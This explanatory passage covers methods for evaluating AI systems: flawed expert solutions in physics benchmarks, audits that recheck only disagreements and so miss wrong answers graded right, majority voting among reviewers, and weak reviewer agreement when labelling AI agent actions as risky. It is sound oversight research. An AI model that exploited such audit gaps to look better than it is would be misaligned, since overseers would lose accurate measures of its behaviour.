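In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, which experts had contributed with solutions. The model at first seemed to have got several wrong, but consulting the experts revealed subtle errors in their solutions. Once the experts corrected the errors, the model's answer was right in every one of these cases, which brought its score to 49 out of 50.

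Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem in older physics tests. Experts examined 152 cases, drawn from three tests based on public sources, where graders had marked all of a model's attempts wrong. They attributed 148 to faulty questions, reference solutions or grading, and only four to the model. But because the experts looked only at answers marked wrong, they could not find wrong answers that graders had marked right. An audit that rechecks only disagreements has the same gap, and tends to make the system look better than it is. Rechecking a random sample of agreements as well would fill that gap.

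Using several reviewers per case reduces careless mistakes. In a content moderation study, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), the majority verdict of three trained reviewers had an F1 score about three points higher than a single reviewer's, measured against subject experts' verdicts.

Some questions may have no single right answer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions by AI agents as risky or not. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A majority vote on such actions shows what most reviewers would tolerate, so an organisation should first decide which risks it accepts and give reviewers that standard.
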